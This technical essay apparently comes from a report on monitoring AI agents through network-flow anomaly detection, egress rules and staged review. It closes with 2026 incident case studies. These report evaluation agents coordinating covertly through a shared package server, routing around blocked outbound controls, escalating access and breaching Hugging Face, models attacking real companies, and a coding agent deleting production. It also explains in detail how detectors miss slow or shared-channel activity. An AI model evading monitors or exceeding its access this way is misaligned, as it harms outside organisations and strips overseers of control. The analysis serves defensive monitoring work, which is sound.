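An agent can do serious harm without contacting any new destinations. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 case in which an AWS coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that manages cloud systems probably sends deletions and ordinary changes to the same interface. If two requests differ only in their content, a profile of traffic destinations and sizes can't distinguish them.

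Harmful and harmless steps can also alternate. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the start of drift as the step after which a session no longer follows any faithful way of doing the task. Some later steps may still look right, for example because the attacker's goal requires the same service as the real task. An anomaly score computed over a short window could therefore return to normal while the agent is still working for the attacker.

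That definition requires a set of faithful ways to do the task. The example company could list most of them for the invoice agent. But the research agent could answer a question about steel prices in thousands of faithful ways, which the company couldn't practically list.

### Many copies that change together

If an agent's own history is a poor guide, an operator can compare the agent with others that do the same job. One simple score is the difference between an agent's value and the median of its peers:

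```
score of agent i = | x_i − median of all x |
```

Suppose the example company runs 30 copies of its research agent, and one uploads 50 MB to outside sites in a day while the others upload almost nothing. That copy's score is about 50. If a faulty tool then makes all 30 upload 50 MB, the median rises to 50 MB and every copy scores zero.

Employees can also change their habits together, as when a company adopts new software. But copies of one agent share a model, a prompt and a set of tools, so a single cause can affect all of them in the same way. Every Claude Code user who installed the updates in *Week 27* and relied on the defaults got the same changes. Using several models makes a shared failure less likely but does not rule it out, as the five models with inflated scores on Commit0 show.

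A gradual update causes the opposite problem. If the company upgraded three of its 30 copies, those three might score highest even if the new version worked perfectly. Comparing each copy with its own past would reveal a change that affected all of them, but would not distinguish a harmful update from a good one.

### Agents that are more regular than people

Many deployed agents are much less open-ended than the research agent. Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 16 of which followed a structured workflow. One insurance agent always checks a patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then the risks. In a separate survey of systems in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some systems that served outside customers could retrieve only from specific document stores.

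*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports similar caution. Participants from four companies said their agents had bounded tasks, such as code review and log analysis, and that people, tests or other safeguards checked the output. None reported an agent completing a whole stage of development by itself. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* finds that agents have recognisable traffic fingerprints, which suggests that their traffic has at least some regularity.

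This is a good argument for profiling narrow agents, but it may not hold for long. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some products have since given agents more freedom, as with the change to Claude Code's background agents. A step limit also doesn't restrict which destinations an agent can reach, since ten web fetches can reach ten new sites.

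Security teams have faced a similar problem with people. User and entity behaviour analytics products learn when, from where and to which systems each employee normally logs in, and often compare employees with colleagues in the same role. But people also travel, change projects and work late before a deadline, any of which can look like the use of a stolen account. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in login records and other security logs, says learned baselines are prone to drift and to "baseline normalisation", in which persistent activity comes to count as normal. It also notes that many automated programs run quietly and steadily by design, so they never depart sharply from their past behaviour.

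An agent with a fixed job should be easier to profile than an employee, because it doesn't travel or check personal email at work. An open-ended agent could be harder to profile, because it can do an accountant's work in one session and a programmer's in the next. The time of day is a useful clue with employees, but with an open-ended agent it may show only when people gave it work.

The most regular agents need anomaly detection least. If the invoice agent needs only six destinations, an egress rule can block all others before any data leaves. A profile would still be useful for problems the rule cannot catch, such as a payment made without checking the supplier register.

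### Repairs and their costs

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to decide in advance which attacks it should find. The simplest way to follow this advice for agents is to build a separate profile for each role. This solves the invoice agent's problem with the unknown server and needs no information about individual tasks. It does little for the research agent, whose role covers many subjects.

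Profiles can be narrower still, but then each has less training data. With three roles, ten tasks per role and three model versions, an operator would need 90 profiles. Split evenly, a thousand training sessions would give each profile about 11. Setting a threshold that only 1% of normal sessions exceed takes at least 100 sessions, and preferably several hundred. A task new to the agent has no profile, and Zavrak's results showed that detection can drop sharply on unfamiliar tasks.

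A single shared model that takes the declared task as an input would avoid splitting the data so finely. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends baselines that depend on both the class of scenario and what the agent has accumulated so far. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed also favoured signs that make sense only in relation to a task, such as doing far more than the task requires or using sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

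*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tests a version of this idea on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which a program can check whether an attack succeeded. A monitor was better at detecting sessions that had strayed from the agent's intended task when it was given a profile of that task. However, the monitors were language models that read the agent's actions, so the result does not show that a profile would help a detector that has only network-flow data.

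The declared task should also come from the person who assigned the work, and the company should record it before the agent reads anything from outside, because hidden instructions in a web page could alter the agent's own account of its task. Some declarations rule out very little. "Process this invoice" implies a handful of destinations, but "find out about this supplier" could justify a visit to almost any site. Storing the text of each task alongside the flows would also add to the privacy problem.

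A detector can model normal behaviour as several modes instead of one average profile, without anyone declaring a task. Zhang and colleagues found this valuable for tool-call graphs. But a detector that pools modes from all roles would accept a coding session that looked like an application session, because that pattern is normal for another agent. Adding modes also covers more of the possible behaviour, so a harmful session is more likely to fall near one of them. The company should therefore fit modes separately for each role.

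Peer comparison works better if the peers don't share a likely cause of failure. *Hodoscope* compares different models on the same work, and the same model on different benchmarks. In the second comparison, cheating that exploits a weakness in one benchmark stands out even if every model does it. The example company could compare its research agent's sessions across tools or departments. Running several models on the same job would cost more, and differences between their styles would cause false alarms.

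Retraining handles legitimate change, but it must be scheduled around known updates. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests running the same tasks repeatedly to measure normal variation, and treating only larger differences as drift. Before an upgrade, the company could run 20 standard tasks ten times with the old version and ten times with the new one. These 400 sessions would show which traffic features had changed, at least for those tasks. Teams that keep an old model running during a migration, as some teams in Pan and colleagues' study did, could make the same comparison with real work.

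The company should keep the old profile until it has checked the new sessions. After that, it could still score traffic against both a recent baseline and an older, fixed one. The fixed baseline would reveal slow changes that the recent one misses because it is updated along with them. It would also raise more false alarms as legitimate work changed, so someone would have to review and replace it from time to time.

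The last option is to score only properties that stay stable. In Yagubyan's tests, the order of tools was more stable than their arguments and more informative about success. When an agent used nearly the same order every time (similarity of at least 0.90), it got the task right in 90% of runs, compared with 61% otherwise. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success.

Flow records don't contain tool names, but some of their features may be similarly stable, such as which internal services an agent contacts, the order in which it contacts them, and how much data it uploads to outside sites. For the research agent, the company could score these features and ignore the names of most websites. Its detector would then miss a small upload to a malicious site.

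Stability isn't proof of good behaviour either. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the model acted consistently in 61 combinations of a model and a hard question, but its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. Differences between runs don't always indicate a problem. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests checking those steps against a reference run. This early check would take little compute, but it would also flag runs that merely started the same task in a different way.

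The table below matches types of agent with the profiles they could probably support. The matches are judgements based on the evidence above, since there appears to be no published comparison of such profiles on agent traffic.

| Type of agent | Likely to stay stable | Likely to keep changing | Profile that can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, such as invoice processing | destinations, order of contacts, typical sizes | number of sessions | one strict profile per workflow |
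| Fixed tools but varied requests, such as customer service | internal services and accounts | order and number of contacts | several modes within the role |
| Coding | repository, package registry, build server | documentation sites, data volume, session length | one profile per model version, with destinations grouped by type |
| Operating applications | addresses of the permitted applications | number of flows, order of contacts | a profile that takes the declared task into account |
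| Web research | internal services, small uploads to outside sites | most outside sites | stable properties only, with websites matched to logged fetches |
| General assistant with subagents | model provider, permitted accounts | almost everything else | separate profiles for its routine tasks, none for the agent as a whole |

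## From anomaly scores to alarms

An anomaly score has no practical effect until someone decides how high it must be to raise an alarm and how to respond to one. The operator usually has to choose the threshold without examples of the harm the detector is meant to find.

### Setting a threshold without labelled attacks

The simplest method is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate and set the threshold from the scores of harmless sessions. To flag 1% of them, the operator scores 1,000 harmless sessions and places the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Zhang and colleagues did this with SKYNET's training sessions. A model often fits its training sessions better than new ones, which would make the threshold too low, so a separate calibration set of harmless sessions is safer.

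Conformal p-values turn the same idea into a guarantee. The p-value of a new session depends on how many of the n calibration sessions scored at least as high:

```
p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)
```

If four of 999 calibration sessions scored at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Flagging every session with a p-value of 0.01 or less will catch at most 1% of harmless sessions on average. This limit holds even if the detector is bad and misses most harmful sessions.

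The average is over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and the false-positive rate from any single set can be higher or lower. With 999 calibration sessions, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. With 99 sessions, the range is about 0.05% to 3%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper bound on the true rate that holds for all thresholds simultaneously, at a chosen confidence level. The bound therefore remains valid even if the operator compares thresholds before picking one.

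An operator might prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The main difficulty, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, is that the p-values all depend on the same calibration set and so are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that false discovery rate control still works under this kind of dependence.

The standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values of m sessions and finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest is at most k·q/m, where q is the tolerated share of alarms that are false. It then flags the k sessions with the lowest p-values. To flag ten of 100,000 sessions with q at 10%, the tenth p-value must be at most 1 in 100,000. That takes at least 99,999 calibration sessions known to be harmless, which few operators have. With exactly that many, all ten flagged sessions would have to score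 higher than every calibration session.

Extreme-value fits try to get by with less data by extrapolating. The operator picks a fairly high score u and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the scores above it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which describes how slowly the tail thins out. The threshold for a very low false-positive rate is then:

```
threshold = u + (σ/ξ) · [ (share above u / target rate)^ξ − 1 ]
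```

Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless sessions score above 4, the scale is 0.5, and the operator wants one false alarm in 10,000 sessions. The threshold is 10.2 if the shape parameter ξ is 0.2, but 7.1 if ξ is close to zero. Fifty scores are too few to distinguish these two shapes reliably, so the extrapolated threshold can be badly wrong.

All three methods assume that future harmless sessions will resemble the calibration sessions, and the extreme-value fit also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the observed scores. Drift breaks the first assumption. If a new kind of harmless task makes up 2% of sessions and half of those exceed the threshold, a false-positive rate of 1% roughly doubles. After an update to the agent's model, recalibrating the threshold takes less work than retraining the detector, since it only requires scores from harmless sessions with the new version. However,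 the old detector may still rank those sessions poorly.

A fourth option is to set no threshold and review, say, the 20 highest-scoring sessions each day. This keeps the workload constant even if the scores shift. However, it produces 20 alarms even on a day when nothing is wrong, and if a faulty tool affects hundreds of sessions in a day, most of them go unreviewed.

### Rare harm and false alarms

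Suppose a large operator runs 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%, close to SKYNET's results. The detector flags nine of the harmful sessions and about 900 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that this problem limits intrusion detection in general. The fallacy is to assume that an alarm from an accurate detector is probably correct, without considering how rare attacks are. Precision depends on recall r, the false-positive rate f and the share of harmful sessions b:

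```
precision = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) )
```

When b is tiny, f affects precision far more than r does. Raising recall to 100% in the example would increase precision only from 1.0% to 1.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009%, a hundredfold reduction. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that the required rate may be unattainably low in some cases.

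At five minutes each, reviewing 909 alarms would take about 76 hours a day, or the full working day of nine or ten people. The operator would probably stop reading the alarms. A lecture from the University of Texas at Austin warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector.

The example company has a smaller version of the same problem. Its three agents run about 360 sessions in an eight-hour day, so the same detector would raise about three false alarms daily, which one person could check. But if one session in 10,000 is harmful, one will occur about every 28 working days, after some 90 false alarms, and the person checking may have lost interest by then.

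These calculations depend heavily on the invented share of harmful sessions. An operator could estimate the false-positive rate by checking a sample of alarms, but missed harmful sessions are much harder to count. In the large operator's example, one harmful session remains among about 99,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Staged incidents are a more practical way to test recall.

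### Many flows in one session

False alarms multiply if the detector scores flows separately and flags a session whenever any flow exceeds the threshold. Li and colleagues recorded an average of 89 flows per session. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per flow, and independent errors, the share of harmless 89-flow sessions with at least one false alarm is:

```
1 − 0.999^89 = 8.5%
```

The large operator would get about 8,500 false alarms a day from a detector that looks excellent on individual flows. Sessions with more flows would be more likely to trigger a false alarm. The probability is about 4% for a session with 40 flows and 20% for one with 219, the average for operating applications. To keep it at 1% for a session with 89 flows, the detector could wrongly flag only about one flow in 8,900.

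False alarms within a session are unlikely to be independent, because an unfamiliar website may produce several odd flows at once. The share of harmless sessions affected could range from 0.1%, if every flow in an affected session raised a false alarm, to 8.9%, if no session had more than one. To avoid guessing where the rate falls in this range, the operator can take the highest flow score from each harmless calibration session and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores, preferably comparing sessions of similar length.

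Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate. A detector that scores an unfinished session five times, with a 1% false-positive rate each time, could flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. SKYNET's threshold and false-positive rate come from finished sessions, so it could flag considerably more harmless sessions if it rescored each one after every step.

### Combining scores within a session

A monitor can summarize a session by its highest flow score, the sum of its flow scores, or their average. Each responds to a different kind of harm. In an invented example, most flows score 0.5 and an ordinary session has a few that score 2.

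| Session | Flows | Highest score | Sum | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 89 | 2 | 47.5 | 0.53 |
| One very unusual upload | 89 | 10 | 57.0 | 0.64 |
| Slow leak in 30 mildly unusual flows | 89 | 2 | 89.5 | 1.01 |
| Long but harmless | 219 | 2 | 117.0 | 0.53 |

The highest score singles out the upload but misses the slow leak. The average does the reverse, since one odd flow among 89 barely changes it. The sum ranks the long harmless session above both harmful ones, so it is useful only for comparing sessions of about the same length.

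Li and colleagues also had to combine flow predictions for the five classifiers that judge single flows. They considered four methods: a plain average, a majority vote, an average weighted by confidence, and the single most confident prediction. For each classifier, they chose the method with the highest accuracy on labelled validation sessions, which was the plain average for FlowLens and YaTC and the majority vote for NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer. A majority vote can flag a session only if the classifier calls more than half of its flows malicious (ties aside), so it is a poor way to find a single bad connection among 89. This may partly explain why the three classifiers that used it found break-ins, which produce many suspicious connections, but no sessions in which the agent wrote malicious code.

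A cumulative-sum test adds up evidence as it arrives. For each new flow score x, it updates a running total C:

```
C = max( 0, previous C + x − k )
alarm when C ≥ h
```

The allowance k is usually about midway between the normal average and the average the operator wants to detect. For the slow leak in the table, k is about 0.75. An ordinary flow then lowers the total by 0.25, but never below zero. A mildly unusual flow raises it by 1.25, which the next five ordinary flows cancel.

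Suppose two ordinary flows follow every mildly unusual flow in the leak. With h at 5, the alarm comes at the sixth unusual flow, 16 flows into the session. The single upload with a score of 10 adds 9.25 and triggers an alarm at once. The test can therefore catch both kinds of harm before the session ends.

Raising h to 10 would prevent more false alarms, but the alarm for the leak would come after 37 flows, and the upload alone would no longer trigger one. If scores are independent, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. But real scores are often not independent. A coding agent that installs 60 packages in a row may produce a long run of mildly unusual flows, which would raise the total as a leak does. The operator should therefore set h by replaying whole harmless sessions in their original order.

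The company could also keep a running total for each agent across sessions. This suits the invoice agent, whose sessions are too short to provide much evidence. If a faulty converter began to leak a little data from each bill, the leak might not stand out in any single session, but the total would climb over the day.

Waiting can also improve the response to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. For agents, the right delay depends on the harm. A slow leak leaves time to gather evidence, but a payment may be irreversible within seconds.

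### Settling the clear cases with egress rules

Anomaly scores are a poor way to enforce a rule that the operator can write down. An egress rule that limits the invoice agent to its six destinations needs no threshold and has no base-rate problem.

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, has a preview version of such rules. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) uses an invoice agent as its example. The operator writes a policy that denies all destinations by default and allows two named hosts, a finance service and a vendor service. The operator attaches the policy to the hosted agent, outside its code, so it also applies to unexpected requests from a new software library. Connections that the platform needs remain open. As of September 2026, Microsoft did not intend the preview for production use.

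The policy can run in audit mode, which lets the operator observe the agent's calls without blocking any, or in enforced mode, which blocks calls to destinations that are not allowed. A few weeks in audit mode could help the example company find out which destinations its agents need before it starts blocking calls. The audit records could also help train an anomaly detector, but someone should check the list of destinations first.

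Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to Azure's sandboxes, describes more detailed rules that can also match a web path or a type of request. The rules can deny or allow traffic by default. An administrator needs full traffic inspection to block anything, because partial inspection does not support denial and turning inspection off bypasses the policy. Full inspection also blocks non-web traffic, except queries to Azure's DNS service.

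The sandbox keeps a log of allowed and denied requests. For an agent with a short list of permitted hosts, a denied request is probably better evidence of misbehavior than a high anomaly score, since the agent or one of its tools tried to do something the operator had explicitly ruled out. The request could still be innocent, for example if a library was checking for updates.

Rules offer limited protection once a destination is permitted. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid*, a November 2026 announcement of network controls for agents, points out that one trusted tool server may offer both a search tool and a tool that deletes records. Agent Grid can allow the first and block the second. It enforces these rules in Azure's network, outside the agent's sandbox, so a compromised agent cannot change them. But a rule that allows uploads to the document store does not specify how many are normal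 for one task. The research agent needs access to most of the web, so its rules can block very little.

Scoring is useful for connections that are permitted but unusual. Adding egress rules will probably lower the detector's precision, because the rules block some of the most conspicuous harmful connections and leave the ambiguous ones. The operator is still safer, since the blocked connections never happen.

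### A second stage of review

A content monitor can check the highest-ranked cases. Suppose the large operator's monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the flow detector's.

| Stage | Sessions examined | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flow-graph detector | 100,000 | 9 | 900 |
| Content monitor | 909 | 8 | 9 |

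A person would then have about 17 sessions to review, nearly half of them harmful. Without the first stage, the content monitor would read all 100,000 sessions, find nine harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The first stage therefore reduces both the number of sessions the monitor reads and the number of false alarms, but it causes roughly one more harmful session to be missed each day.

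The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. An agent with an unfamiliar task may make unusual connections and write unusual tool arguments, so both stages could wrongly flag it. If the content monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless sessions that the first stage flagged, 90 false alarms would remain and only about 8% of the alarms would be real. The operator should therefore measure the second stage on harmless sessions that the first has flagged, since its results on ordinary sessions may be misleading.

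The content monitor can't catch sessions that the flow detector doesn't flag, which is a reason to set the flow detector's threshold fairly low. Suppose a lower threshold raised the flow detector's recall to 95% and its false-positive rate to 5%. The content monitor would read about 5,000 sessions instead of 909, and a person would get eight or nine real alarms and 50 false ones. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed session can do.

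Google already sells this kind of staged review in a preview product, though not with network flows. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses lightweight statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions from the agents' logs and traces. The second analyses those sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of the result. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. All three run separately from the agents, so they don't slow the agents down, but they also can't stop an action before it happens.

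Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reports that the second layer uses a language model and gives the example of an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the call until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit policy, yet the pattern is unusual. Flow records might also show an abnormally large download from the inventory server, but they could not show whether the user had a good reason to want the catalogue.

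Google's service requires logs that contain the agent's prompts and responses, and it covers only agents built with Google's development kit and deployed on its platform. A flow detector could cover agents from several vendors and keep the text of most sessions out of the first stage. Google's overview gives no recall or false-positive rate, so we cannot tell how well the layers work in practice.

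Google also keeps fixed detectors for known kinds of attack. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists searches for cloud credentials and the use of programs that hide data inside ordinary files. The service also looks for connections to known bad addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. A match can go straight to a person, whatever the session's anomaly score.

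### Responding to an alarm

The response should depend on how likely the alarm is to be right and how much harm a wrong response would do. Fuller logging does little harm, so the large operator could apply it to all 909 sessions that the first stage flags. But logging that starts after an alarm misses the event that caused it. It would be better to record every session in detail, keep the recordings for about a day, and then delete those from sessions that raised no alarm. This means briefly storing private material, even if nobody reads it.

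Pausing an agent is more disruptive. Few operators would accept 900 unnecessary pauses a day, but nine might be tolerable. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could also leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish. The invoice agent is easier to pause safely, because the company can hold the payment and let the rest of the session continue.

Cutting off an agent's access can take longer than an operator expects. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, tested this with a small claims-handling agent on Microsoft's cloud. After Wiggers removed the agent's permission to read a storage account, its reads kept succeeding for 60 seconds, six in all. According to Microsoft documentation that Wiggers quotes, such a change can take up to ten minutes to take effect. This was one run on one service, but it shows that operators can't rely on revoking permission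 to stop an agent immediately.

Stopping an agent faster requires a control that every request must pass through. In Wiggers's setup, a gateway checks a list of disabled agents before it forwards any call to the model, and refuses calls from agents on the list. An agent cut off from its model can't choose new actions, but a script it has already started could keep running, so the operator would also need to block the connections of the agent's container.

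Microsoft is adding similar responses to its commercial products, with controls that monitor risky agents and restrict their access (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track*). Automatic restriction saves the minutes a person would take to react, but it also makes every false alarm more disruptive.

The delays at each stage add up. Suppose a flow record arrives one minute after a suspicious upload, the detector scores it within a second, the content monitor takes another minute, and removing the agent's access takes one more. The agent has had at least three minutes to continue. With the 40-minute median wait that Zhao and Hassan measured for existing flow-graph detectors, it would have had most of an hour. An alarm at that point might still help the operator change stolen passwords or warn the owner of an affected system, but most of the data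 could already be gone.

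## What network records could have shown in the agent incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems in ways their operators had not intended. The published accounts are detailed but don't include flow records. We can therefore only infer from those accounts what the flow graphs would have contained and whether a detector would have flagged anything.

### OpenAI's package server

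OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program. The agents worked in isolated containers but could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's research network. The server fetched packages from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this server to post messages to one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

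The message board began in training runs, weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a file to the server on April 20. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the server, so they didn't need to break in.

On May 26, agents got the server to contact outside sites for them. They gained administrator access a month later, and on July 4 their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. By July 8, agents had internet access again and a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

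The table lists the edges a flow graph would probably have contained. The web cache was a separate service that gave some agents controlled access to web content.

| Edge | Ordinary traffic | Added by the agents | Likely to stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to package server | package downloads | notes, shared files and tools | only by volume |
| Package server to package registries | package downloads | little | no |
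| Package server to other outside sites | probably none | requests for the agents, from May 26 | yes |
| Web cache to outside sites | varied browsing | uploads to Hugging Face, May 26 | probably not |
| Research machines to one another | probably limited | port sweep, by June 27 | yes |

Agents had permission to contact the package server, so using it as a message board added no new edges to the graph. Two agents that exchanged notes had no edge between them, and each had the same edge to the server as an agent that only installed software. Using credentials as nodes would not have helped much, because all these agents shared a login and would have connected to the same node.

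The direction of traffic is a slightly better clue, because an agent that installs packages receives far more data than it sends, while one that shares a tool has to upload it. But an agent may send no more data to post a short note than to make an ordinary download request. On the second message board, agents wrote messages into folder names, so they could post without uploading a file.

The volume was clearly abnormal by July 4. A detector that counts connections, such as MIDAS, would probably have scored a sudden rise highly, but it might have missed a slow one. If traffic to the server had grown by 5% a day from May 12, by July 4 it would have been about 13 times its original level but only 21% above the average of the previous seven days. A profile retrained every week would have treated the message board's traffic as normal.

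A rise in use of the server could also have had an innocent explanation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11. An analyst might reasonably have expected such a model to use the server more.

### The server's own connections

The package server's outbound edges would probably have given the best early warning. A package server normally needs to reach only a few registries, so its destinations should be about as stable as the invoice agent's. On May 26 it began to contact other hosts. A learned score would probably have flagged these connections. A rule listing the permitted registries would also have flagged them and could have blocked them. Either warning would have come 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

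On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, and the agent then went through the package server. The controls on the agents were of little use while the server could still connect to arbitrary sites for them. An analyst would also have needed the server's log to find out which agent was behind each request, because the outside connection came from the server.

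*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' outside investigation of evidence left on public websites, found that the agents could at first only read web pages. They got around this by chaining ordinary web services, and created almost a million short links. If they created the links between July 8 and July 19, they averaged nearly one a second. A link shortener would be an unusual destination for a package server. However, other services may have made some of these requests for the agents, so the server's flow records might show only part of the activity.

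The web cache would have been harder to monitor. On May 26, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and to run a small program there that relayed further requests. The cache probably had a long, changing list of destinations, and Hugging Face is an ordinary site for AI research, so a score for new destinations would have helped little. A rule that allowed the cache to read pages but not to upload might have stopped the agents from creating the repository.

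### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI noticed parts of this activity before July 11. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports or machines to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

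The outage on July 4 led to a second investigation, which found that agents had administrator access to the server. But the people leading the response did not understand why the message board mattered.

A flow-graph detector should be able to catch a port sweep, but here it would only have repeated a warning that OpenAI already had two weeks before the break-in. Such an alarm is also easy to dismiss during a hacking evaluation, because scanning may be part of the task. If enough earlier runs included scans, the detector could learn to score them as normal.

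The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face. It concerned unusual calls to identity services by roles associated with the package server. A graph that included those roles as nodes might have shown the calls as new edges. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

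OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved this monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. The inference that the server's outbound edges would have given a warning on May 26 also benefits from hindsight.

OpenAI has since limited outbound access to approved destinations and barred high-risk workloads from reaching the live internet, directly or through another service. Separate controls raise an alert if a workload tries to bypass these limits. For approved connections, OpenAI lists intrusion detection, exfiltration detection (for data leaving the network) and volumetric detection (for unusual amounts of traffic). It is also adding decoys that should trigger an alert when an intruder accesses them.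 The report does not specify whether the traffic detectors learn what traffic is normal or use fixed thresholds.

### The intrusion from Hugging Face's side

Anomaly detection helped find the agents at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection pipeline in which a language model separates real signals from noise in security data. Several signals together revealed the intrusion, but Hugging Face does not specify whether they included network flows. The incident is therefore evidence for anomaly detection in general, not for flow graphs in particular.

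Flow-graph detectors would probably have been better suited to Hugging Face's network than to OpenAI's. The agents moved from a data-processing machine into several internal clusters, which usually requires connections between machines that rarely communicate. Link predictors such as Euler give such connections high anomaly scores. The agents also joined an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network and copied source code through it. That machine would have been a new node in the flow graph, with a path to the code repositories.

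The compromised machines checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The dataset was on Hugging Face's own platform, so connecting to it was probably normal for machines that process datasets. But 720 evenly spaced checks an hour look like beaconing. A detector might have recognised the pattern if each check had its own flow record. If the checks shared a connection, or each record covered a full minute, the regularity would have been much harder to see.

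According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Even a detector with the 40-minute median wait that Zhao and Hassan measured could have raised an alarm within that time. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Records from both companies also helped establish who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

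### Anthropic's evaluations with accidental internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. In each of these six runs, Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

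In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain shared the fictional target's name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found all three on July 24, the day after it began the review. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

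In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

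The four incidents involved seven runs, so the first stage forwarded about 1.3 million transcripts for every run that was part of an incident. A transcript can cause a false alarm by containing a web address that the agent never contacted, and some of the environments in this wider search may have allowed internet access. Flow records would have removed the first kind of false alarm, because they contain only traffic that occurred.

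In a closed environment, it is enough to flag every outside edge except the one to the model provider. This rule would have flagged all seven runs. Each run was active for roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an alert a few minutes after the first outside connection could probably have prevented much of the harm. The recorder would have needed to be independent of the environment's settings, since everyone wrongly believed those were correct. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

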